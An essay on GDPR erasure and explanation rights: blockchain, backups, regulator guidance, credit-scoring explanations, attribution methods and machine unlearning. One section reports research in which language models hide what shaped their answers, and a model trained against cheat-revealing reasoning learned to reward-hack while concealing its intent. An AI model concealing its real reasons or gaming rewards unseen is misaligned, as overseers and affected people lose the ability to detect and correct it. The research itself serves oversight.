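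In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people behind them, but not necessarily for a recipient that cannot. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the final text for not explaining when hashing or encryption anonymises data in light of that ruling. The EDPB dealt with the judgment in separate guidelines on anonymisation, adopted at the same meeting, according to the Maltese authority IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026).

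The ruling probably matters most before anyone asks for erasure, while the company can identify the customer and the node operators cannot. The Cardano Foundation, which supports the public blockchain Cardano, argued for this kind of relative test in its *Response to public consultation on EDPB Guidelines 02/2025* (2025). It feared that a broad definition of personal data could make an entire chain personal data because of one block, and give all node operators duties they can't perform.

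Several respondents objected that the draft treated node operators as controllers. The GBBC compared nodes to internet routers, which pass data along without deciding why. Kerrigan, McClory and Marshall (2025) wrote in *Response to EDPB Draft Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data* that nodes on permissionless chains can't exercise control over the data. The AEPD had already disputed this view. Node operators choose which network to join and which updates to install, and some reorder transactions for profit.

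Under the EDPB's final guidelines, whether an operator is a controller depends on the facts. Operators who only check that transactions follow technical rules might not be controllers, but those who decide together on changes to the rules may be. The EDPB encourages the second group to form a legal entity that can take responsibility. If no operator is a controller, the duty to erase falls only on the company, which cannot reach the copies.

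The French association ADAN called deleting an entire chain to honour one request disproportionate. Bitkom asked how anyone could do it when nobody is in charge. The EDPB kept the sentence on deletion without giving an example for a public chain. It also kept its preference for permissioned chains, because they make it easier to say who is responsible. It classed the complaint that it would "ban Bitcoin" as ideological, and said that most of the critical comments misunderstood the GDPR or concerned matters outside its powers. Slaughter and May found very few changes from the draft.

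Some of the criticism deserved a fuller reply, because a person who wants to use Bitcoin can't switch to a database the way a shop can. The guidelines may still leave room for Bitcoin, since they allow a company to keep personal data for as long as the chain exists if it can show that this is necessary and proportionate. One could argue that Bitcoin meets this condition, because nobody can fully verify the chain without all its blocks. But someone would have to make and document that case, and it isn't clear who would do so for a network without an owner.

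### A rule for chains that do not exist yet

For companies choosing a system now, the EDPB's guidelines mostly rule out uses of blockchain that can't comply with the right to erasure. Companies may not put readable personal data on a chain unless they can justify keeping it there permanently, and they must use another system if they can't make the entries anonymous later. The guidelines adjust the rule slightly by accepting anonymisation in place of deletion. Customers lose little if the company anonymises the data well, because information that can't identify anyone is outside the GDPR anyway. Neither the guidelines nor Article 17 itself is technology forcing.

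The EDPB addresses its guidelines to controllers "planning to use" a blockchain, and they offer little help with names already on one. Neither the guidelines nor the report on the consultation mentions an authority ordering anyone to erase or shut down a public chain. If no authority acts, the customer's name will stay in block 400, and non-enforcement will in effect adjust the rule for older records like it.

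An authority could still try to get individual node operators to delete the record. The AEPD did something similar after a Spanish medical centre leaked highly sensitive patient data in 2008 through eMule, a file-sharing network. It traced the copies by the file's hash, ordered the people within its jurisdiction to remove them, and asked those abroad to do the same. Some nodes already discard old blocks to save space, so operators who complied with such an order would not necessarily have to leave the network. But the AEPD could only ask operators outside Spain to delete the record, and if even one declined, anyone could still look it up on that node.

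## What is left of erasure when backups may wait?

Companies can have trouble erasing data even from copies that nobody else holds. Suppose the company had kept its customers' records in an ordinary database from the start. When a customer asks for erasure, the company can delete her record the same afternoon. But it also has dozens of backups, copies of the whole database kept in case the live one fails, and her record is in all of them. The GDPR itself gives the company a reason to make these backups, because Article 32 lists the ability to restore personal data quickly after an incident among its security measures.

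### Why one record is hard to remove

Backup software typically compresses the database, writes it out as one large file and calculates a checksum, a short value used later to check whether the file has changed. To delete one record, the company has to unpack the file into a working database, remove the record, compress the database again and calculate a new checksum. If this process introduces an error, the company may not find out until it needs the backup.

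Many organisations also make some of their backups unalterable for a set period to protect them from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals who use it often attack the backups too, because a victim with a good copy has less reason to pay. Storage that blocks all changes for a year can protect a copy even from an intruder with an administrator's password, but it also prevents the company from deleting a customer's data from that copy during the year.

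A few months after the GDPR began to apply, *Backups and the right to be forgotten in the GDPR* (Politou, Michota and colleagues, 2018) already described organisational, business and technical obstacles to erasing data from backups.

### How long the record survives

Suppose the company makes a copy every night and keeps the latest 30. It also makes a copy on the first of each month and keeps the latest 12. The customer asks for erasure on 10 March, and the company deletes her from the live database that afternoon. If she has been a customer for more than a year, her record is still in all 42 copies.

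The last nightly copy with her record dates from 9 March, and the company overwrites it on 8 April. The last monthly copy with her record dates from 1 March, but the company keeps it until 1 March of the following year, almost twelve months after her request. If the company kept only three monthly copies, her record would be gone by 1 June.

Until then, restoring a backup can bring the record back. Suppose the company discovers in June that intruders broke in during March. It no longer trusts any copy made since the break-in, so it restores the one from 1 March. This puts the customer back in the live database, along with everyone else whose data the company has erased since that date, and she may start getting its newsletter again.

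The company can prevent this by keeping a list of erasures, with a customer number and a date for each. After the restore, and before staff get access, a script deletes the records of everyone on the list again. The company has to store the list outside the database, or the restore would replace it with the version from 1 March, which doesn't include her. The script also has to run before the next backup, or her record will be copied into it. If that backup is a monthly one, she has to wait another year.

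### Keys and random characters

The customer can avoid most of the wait if the company encrypts each customer's record with a separate key and stores the keys away from the backups. When the company destroys her key, her record becomes unreadable in all 42 copies at once, including those that can't be altered.

The keys need backups too, because losing them would destroy every customer's data. If the company keeps old copies of the keys for seven days, it can still recover her record for a week instead of a year. The method doesn't cover older backups the company made without it, or her name in an employee's email. The EDPB has left open whether destroying a key counts as erasure, but its worry that encryption weakens over time matters much less for a private copy that the company will overwrite within a year.

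If the company can still alter its backups, it can replace the customer's name and address with random characters. Her row stays in the database, so an old invoice that refers to it still works after a restore. The company has to open every copy and replace everything that could identify her. If it leaves her date of birth, postcode and purchases, someone may still recognise her.

### "Beyond use" in the UK

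The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), introduced the idea of putting data "beyond use" in 2012, under an older data protection law. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012), the ICO wanted organisations to treat archived data like live data, but thought that inert data were less likely to harm anyone. Out-Law's *Firms do not always need to delete personal data* sets out its four conditions. The organisation had to:

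1. be unable to use the data in a decision about a person or in any way that affects them, or at least not try to;
2. give no other organisation access to the data;
3. protect them with appropriate security;
4. commit to deleting them permanently if that ever became possible.

An organisation that met all four conditions did not have to show people the data it still held about them, and the ICO would not act against it for keeping the data too long. A court could still order it to hand over the data. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, the firm behind Out-Law, expected other regulators to disagree with the ICO about accepting a promise not to try to use the data. He also asked how an organisation could show that it would keep this promise.

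The ICO now asks for more. Organisations must take steps to erase data from backups as well as live systems, and must be "absolutely clear" with people about what will happen to the backup copies. They may leave the data in a backup until they overwrite it on "an established schedule", provided they use the backup for nothing else. The schedule is the main improvement, because the 2012 promise to delete when possible might never have led to deletion. In the example, the company would have to tell the customer that her record will stay in its backups until next March.

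### California's delay without a date

California also lets businesses wait, but its rule on backups does not require a schedule. Under the state's regulations, as reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, a business may delay deleting data from an archived or backup system until it restores the system to active use, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. The state's attorney general has said that backups are not exempt and that the duty is "simply delayed", according to the legal news site JD Supra. BCLP's *When honoring a right to be forgotten request* (2020) likewise says that businesses must delete data from their backups, though not immediately.

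In the example, the June restore would end the delay and oblige the company to delete the customer's record from the restored database. But if nobody ever used the backup again, this rule alone would let the record stay there indefinitely. Another part of the state's privacy law should set some limit, because it forbids businesses to keep personal information longer than is reasonably necessary. The company could keep its list of erasures, since the regulations expressly allow a business to keep a record of the request so that the data stay deleted.

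### The Polish authority's stricter answer

In November 2025 Poland's data protection authority, UODO, answered a data protection officer who had found conflicting advice on whether data must be deleted from backups at once or can stay until the organisation overwrites the copy. UODO reasons in *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) that keeping a backup is a form of processing, so all the GDPR's rules apply to it. Since Article 17 has no exception for technical difficulty, controllers must delete the data from backups too, and Article 25 obliges them to choose backup systems that make this possible.

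If deleting a record could damage the rest of a backup, UODO points to a guide by Poland's digital ministry, which suggests restoring the copy to the main database by hand, deleting the record and backing up the result. According to the guide, this takes a lot of time, but UODO does not accept that as a reason to refuse. If each restore took three hours, the company in the example would need 126 hours to remove one customer from 42 copies, though it could handle many requests in one round. Each restore would also briefly bring back the records of everyone else the company had erased since making that copy.

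The Polish consultancy ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* (2025) argues that nobody could follow this advice in practice. It describes an unsolvable conflict with NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which it says leads organisations to keep unalterable copies. The conflict is probably smaller, because the directive requires backup management but not unalterable copies, and a company could lock its copies for a month instead of a year. Separate keys would also help. But ODO 24 is right that a company that already has a year of locked copies cannot do what UODO asks.

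According to ODO 24, other authorities are more lenient. Denmark's authority requires deletion from backups where technically feasible, and otherwise recommends a register of erasures. France's CNIL lets the record expire with the copy, as long as the organisation tells the person when that will happen and makes sure a restore won't bring the data back. Even the Polish digital ministry, in a separate guide for financial technology firms, accepted that organisations don't have to remove individual records from a backup.

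Like the EDPB's guidelines, UODO's statement does not bind the courts. UODO also warns that not every article in the bulletin where the statement appeared is UODO's official position, although this article describes its answer as the authority's own.

### What the EDPB's survey found

*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the EDPB's February report on its survey of erasure practices, also covers backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may not always be advisable, but says organisations that leave their backups unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out on restored systems "as much as possible". This is a surprisingly mild position for a body that rejects technical impossibility as an excuse. The two positions can be reconciled, because the reason for leaving a backup unchanged is to protect other people's data, which the GDPR also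 requires. But the EDPB does not state this explicitly, and the Polish answer follows more directly from its general principle.

Each participating authority chose which organisations to contact. Nine carried out formal investigations of between three and nine organisations each, and the other 23 used the questionnaire for fact-finding. Denmark's authority picked six online casinos, while Estonia's and Greece's chose retailers with loyalty programmes. The Bulgarian and Polish authorities contacted thousands of organisations. In all, the authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers, 431 of them from the public sector.

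Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for handling erasure requests that affected backups, and many left backup data out of their responses to requests without giving a reason. Some relied on new copies overwriting old ones, sometimes after a month. Others said that they could not change part of a copy, or had trouble deleting data from old systems and large cloud services. One controller used a tool that, at the end of the retention period, moved a person's data from all its systems to a separate one that employees could not open, and deleted the data a month later.

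The most worrying answers came from Germany, where, according to the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), some controllers never delete personal data from backups and have nothing in place to stop erased data from returning after a restore. Some did not know that they would have to repeat the deletions.

Nobody has yet settled how long a controller may wait. One authority found it hard to tell whether controllers that deleted backup data in stages over long periods were acting "without undue delay". The EDPB says only that it may consider further guidance on what the phrase means for backups. It could mean that a delay is undue once the controller no longer needs the copy for recovery. The company in the example could then easily justify keeping its 30 nightly copies. It would find it harder to justify keeping an eleven-month-old copy, though intruders sometimes go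 unnoticed for months, which can make an old copy necessary.

### What questionnaire answers can show

Answers like those from Germany are good evidence that a problem exists, since an organisation has little reason to falsely tell its regulator that it never deletes anything from its backups. They don't reliably show how common the problem is. Half of the authorities raised concerns, but that doesn't mean half of the organisations had problems, because an authority might mention the issue after hearing about it from only a few.

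The sample makes any percentage hard to interpret. In the four countries with the lowest response rates, between 0.6% and 14% of the organisations answered. Those that chose to answer are probably better organised than those that did not, so the actual situation may be worse. But more than half of the answers came from public bodies, and the authorities that compared the sectors found private organisations generally better prepared, so it could also be better.

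Most of the organisations had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years, so many were describing procedures they had never used. The Danish authority reported no technical problems, but it had asked only the six casinos. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked those institutions for little more than statistics and filled in the rest from its other supervisory work, according to the EDPB. Some authorities did compare the answers with internal documents. A better check would be to have an organisation restore an old backup and search the restored data for people whose data it had erased.

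### Does waiting empty the right?

Defenders of waiting can point out that the customer gets most of what she wants on the first day. The company stops emailing her and can no longer use her record in decisions or share it. Her data remain only in a backup that nobody reads and that protects the other customers. In a hospital, patients could lose far more from a damaged backup than a former patient loses from a year's delay in erasure.

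Critics can reply that backups can be stolen too. In 2022, attackers stole a backup of customers' password vaults from the password manager LastPass. If the customer asked for erasure because a violent former partner is looking for her, her address is as dangerous in a stolen backup as in the live database. The company holding her data also decides how long she has to wait, because it chooses how many copies to keep. Outsiders can't easily check whether it ever opens them.

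The critics are right about the risk of theft, which is a reason to encrypt backups and keep them for less time rather than edit each copy. Editing would take longer, and every restore would create another working copy that thieves could find. Regulators could limit a company's control over the schedule by setting a maximum age for backups or requiring it to justify any copy older than a few months.

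The ICO's present guidance also allows much less than an exemption would. To delay erasing data from a backup, a company must erase the live record within the usual time limit, use the backup only for recovery and overwrite it on a known date. A feasibility clause, by contrast, may suspend a duty for as long as the obstacle lasts. The blockchain company could not meet the ICO's conditions, because anyone can read the entry on a public chain and it never expires. An AI developer could not easily meet them by filtering a person's details out of a model's answers, since the model would stay in daily use. The German controllers without a record of their erasures do not meet them either, because after a restore they could not tell whose data to delete again.

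## Do available explanations satisfy the right to explanation?

A company may be unable to tell a customer why its software refused her a loan. Traditional credit scoring added up points that a bank employee could read off a sheet. Many newer systems are machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and store them as thousands to billions of numbers that mean little on their own. People call such a model a black box because even its developers often can't say how it got from an application to a refusal.

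### Whether the GDPR contains the right

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

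Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but impose no duties of their own.

Two Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, started the dispute in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation had to show at least how the inputs relate to the prediction.

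In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a company can give in advance, from the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 of the regulation require "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time a company obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it too requires only the general account. They also noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version kept it only in a non-binding recital.

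Selbst and Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it, so it must at least help her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations can be separated, because someone who knows how a system works and which data it used can work out why it made a particular decision. This is true of a points system but less so of a black box, because nobody understands how a black box works well enough to trace its decisions that way.

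### The Court of Justice's two credit cases

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. A German lender had turned a woman down after the credit agency SCHUFA reported unfavourably on her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

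In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The German court that referred the case had thought a different answer would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain anything and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

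A company can still stay outside Article 22 by leaving the decision to an employee, but only if the employee really makes it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud. Other limits are still uncertain. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), an Austrian court has asked whether Article 22 covers an online shop that automatically refuses "buy now, pay later" to people with poor credit ratings.

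The argument about explanations ended with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

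An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should disclose the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could check that what it disclosed was true.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their case. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the woman's data, in a concise form that she could follow. The Court added that a system's complexity does not relieve a company of this duty.

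The Court did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not by itself a concise and intelligible explanation. If the agency used a model made of 500 decision trees, a common type in credit scoring, it could give the woman hundreds of pages showing every tree, and she would still not know why she was refused. *Data Protection Report*, a blog by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, concludes that companies "indeed should not" disclose the algorithm. That goes a little too far, since the Court said only that a formula is not enough.

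According to the judgment, it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether this would be enough in her case. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used "and how they have been used".

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting access and decides how much that person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on consumer law, points out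 that people still have no direct right to see the weights. Data Protection Report asks whether authorities have the technical expertise to assess them.

This route matters in a case like the Austrian one, where the agency's account seemed to contradict the facts. A person cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it describes the calculation the agency "actually applied", but an authority that also has the model can find out.

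### The AI Act's version

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment and university admission. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the decision based on the system's output.

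Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendment left that date unchanged. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employer could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

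Courts have started to ask about Article 86 of the AI Act anyway. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (2025), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the Sofia court asked whether he can use the article to find out how the company's software calculated them (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) thought that neither this case nor a second one could succeed under Article 86 yet, partly because of the timing.

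People who are refused credit will mostly have to use other laws, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive does provide it. Under Article 18(8) of the directive, a consumer can ask a lender for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

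### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on the regulation requires less than the Court of Justice does. The lender must name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, even if she can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why they counted against her. The commentary suggests two ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the factors. It can name those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for applicants who only just passed.

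In May 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to black-box models. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders must give precise reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

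This was a clear case of stopping the use of a technology that cannot comply, but the Bureau revoked the circular on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it with dozens of other documents revoked that day. The act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, so an applicant's lawyer can still argue that they rule out an unexplainable model, but can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current guidance.

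### What the methods produce

Suppose a lender approves a loan if 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 2 × missed payments is at least 10. An applicant who earns 24,000 and has missed two payments scores 12 − 4 = 8, so the lender refuses her.

This rule is an interpretable model, meaning a person can follow the whole calculation. The lender can tell her that each additional thousand of income adds half a point, each missed payment takes away two, and she was two points short. She then knows exactly why the lender refused her, though not why it chose those weights.

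A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have altered the decision. With an income of 28,000 she would have scored 14 − 4 = 10, and with one fewer missed payment 12 − 2 = 10, so either change would have been enough. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also describes semi-factual explanations, which identify changes that would not have altered the decision. For example, an income of 27,000 would still have left her half a point short.

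A lender can produce counterfactuals even if its model is a black box. It runs altered copies of a rejected application through the model until one is approved. The lender does not need to understand what happens inside the model, and anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the approved copy again.

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a result. The best-known are LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this formula are the explanation. For the lender's rule, LIME should find weights close to 0.5 and −2. For a black box, the formula describes the model only roughly, and only for applicants like her.

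SHAP starts from the average score and adds the applicant's details one at a time, measuring how much each changes the score. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the software usually avoids computing them all. In the example, the order makes no difference. If the average applicant earns 34,000 and has missed one payment, the average score is 17 − 2 = 15. The applicant's lower income reduces the score by 5 points and her additional missed payment reduces it by 2, which leaves her with 8. Income is therefore the main reason for the refusal.

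But the main reason depends on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose the people who barely pass earn 25,000 on average and have missed one payment, so they score 10.5. Compared with them, she loses half a point for her income and 2 points for her additional missed payment, so missed payments become the main reason. The American commentary allows either comparison, so two honest lenders with the same rule could give the same woman different main reasons.

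### Tests of attribution methods

With a real black box, the methods can disagree even more. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to the same models and predictions, using data that included German credit records. They compared which inputs each method ranked highest and whether it scored an input as helping or hurting, and often found disagreement. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often run into such disagreements in their own work, and most had no principled way to choose between the results.

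A company can also deliberately build a model that these methods will explain wrongly. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on artificial applications, which often look unlike those of real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that decided by race alone when it received a real person's data, but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial application, much as Volkswagen's software switched on the emission controls during a laboratory test. LIME mostly attributed the model's decisions to the input used by the harmless rule. SHAP was harder to fool, but it often missed the role of race too.

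Lenders can get an explanation they like without such tricks. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company and the person it refuses have opposing interests, and the company chooses the explanation method and its settings. In the example, a lender that wants to avoid complaints about its records of missed payments could choose the comparison that makes income the main reason.

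### Language models that give their own reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a simpler solution. An employer that uses one to screen job applications could send each rejected candidate the reasoning the model wrote. This explanation would be concise and easy to read, but it might be wrong.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

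Without planted hints, the failures are rarer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only contradictions, so a model could pass it and still leave out of its explanations something that influenced every answer in the same direction.

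In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several language models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models recommended interviews at rates that differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers found no trace of this bias in the models' written reasoning, so a rejected candidate who received that reasoning would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

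Training can make the problem worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to cheat without revealing that intention in its reasoning.

The OpenAI experiment was about programming, so it is not direct evidence about hiring or credit, but its lesson for the law is still fairly clear. An employer would have an incentive to train a model to give reasons that sound acceptable, and that training might make the reasons sound better without changing the decisions. A model's own account should therefore not count as the procedure "actually applied" unless somebody has checked it. Karvonen and Marks detected the bias by changing the names and running the applications again, which is a counterfactual test of the kind the Court of Justice had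 in mind. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an employer would have to repeat the test many times.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is the wrong goal when a decision can seriously harm someone. She first points out that an explanation that matched a lender's black box in every case would be an equally good model, so the lender could use it instead. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

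Rudin also denies that black boxes are usually more accurate. She reports that a carefully built interpretable model often does about as well on data with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use. In 2018 her team entered a competition to explain a black box that predicted whether people would repay home loans, but instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate.

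Two examples can't establish a general rule. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard interpretable model. Even a small improvement can be worth millions to a large bank. It can also help applicants, because the bank refuses fewer people who would have repaid. Rudin could answer that logistic regression is a weak comparison, because newer interpretable methods, including her own, often do better.

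Another reply is that people may not benefit from seeing how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated flat prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. Data Protection Report cites similar research on credit decisions by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which people who received more detail about an algorithm's workings showed worse judgement on average. This is a good reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't count against interpretable models themselves, because a lender can shorten a true explanation more safely than an approximate one.

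Rudin's argument is weakest for photographs and free text, where interpretable models have generally been less accurate than black-box models. It is persuasive for credit scoring, because lenders have the kind of data it applies to and a slightly better prediction does not justify using a model that nobody can explain to the applicant. If an authority barred black-box models from credit decisions, lenders could also switch to an interpretable model, whereas the order against ChatGPT left no usable replacement.

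### What a refused applicant can do with the answer

Companies can deliver what the Court of Justice asked for, at least if a counterfactual is enough. A lender has to keep the data and the version of the model that produced the decision, because a later version might produce a different one. It also has to choose changes that make sense together, since a model may produce odd results if someone's income doubles while the taxes she pays stay the same. This costs money, but it is technically feasible.

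A court could still read "the procedure and principles actually applied" more strictly and demand a full account of how a black-box model combined the data. Researchers can give only a partial account for a large neural network. The lender could not use complexity as an excuse, so it would have to switch to a model it can explain. The judgment does not settle whether this stricter reading is correct, and Data Protection Report notes that it is still unclear what the owner of a black-box model has to provide.

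A counterfactual is most useful for contesting a decision when the data are wrong. The applicant in the example learns that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. If she can show that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, she should get the loan. If the data are right, she at least learns what to improve, although she can't undo a missed payment.

The method protects applicants much less against an unfair rule, because the lender chooses which counterfactuals to mention. Suppose a second lender also subtracts 2 points from anyone who lives in a certain district, and approves applicants who score at least 8. The same woman lives there, so she scores 12 − 4 − 2 = 6. Like the first lender, this one can truthfully tell her that an income of 28,000 or one fewer missed payment would have been enough. It doesn't have to tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had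 lived elsewhere. The Court's requirement that the lender tell her which of her data it used partly solves this problem, because the list would have to include her address and she would then know to ask about it.

Górski argues that technical explanations often obscure the reasons for a decision and create a "regulatory fiction" of transparency. He wants companies to also justify their decisions with legal and social reasons that an applicant can dispute. The second lender would then have to defend its use of the district. But a justification has the same weakness as a language model's account, because a skilled writer can justify a decision that was made for another reason. Companies would still have to provide an accurate explanation alongside the justification.

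Some unfairness cannot be detected from a single case. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. Falsely accused families had to repay money. A family could learn that the model had used its income and nationality without knowing how other families had fared. An authority with access to the model could rerun thousands of files with only the nationality changed, before anyone had to repay.

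## Can personal data be removed from a trained AI model?

Suppose a woman posted her phone number and an account of her illness on a web forum. An AI developer copied the forum along with billions of other pages and trained a language model on the text. If she asks for her data to be erased, the forum can delete her post, and the developer can delete its stored copy of the page once it finds it. Neither step changes the model, because the developer finished training it months ago.

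### Why there is no row to delete

A language model uses numbers called parameters to predict the next word in a text. During training, a program gives the model a passage, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and adjusts the parameters very slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this until trillions of words have shifted the same parameters, and no group of them belongs to any one passage. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model, as they could delete an entry in a database.

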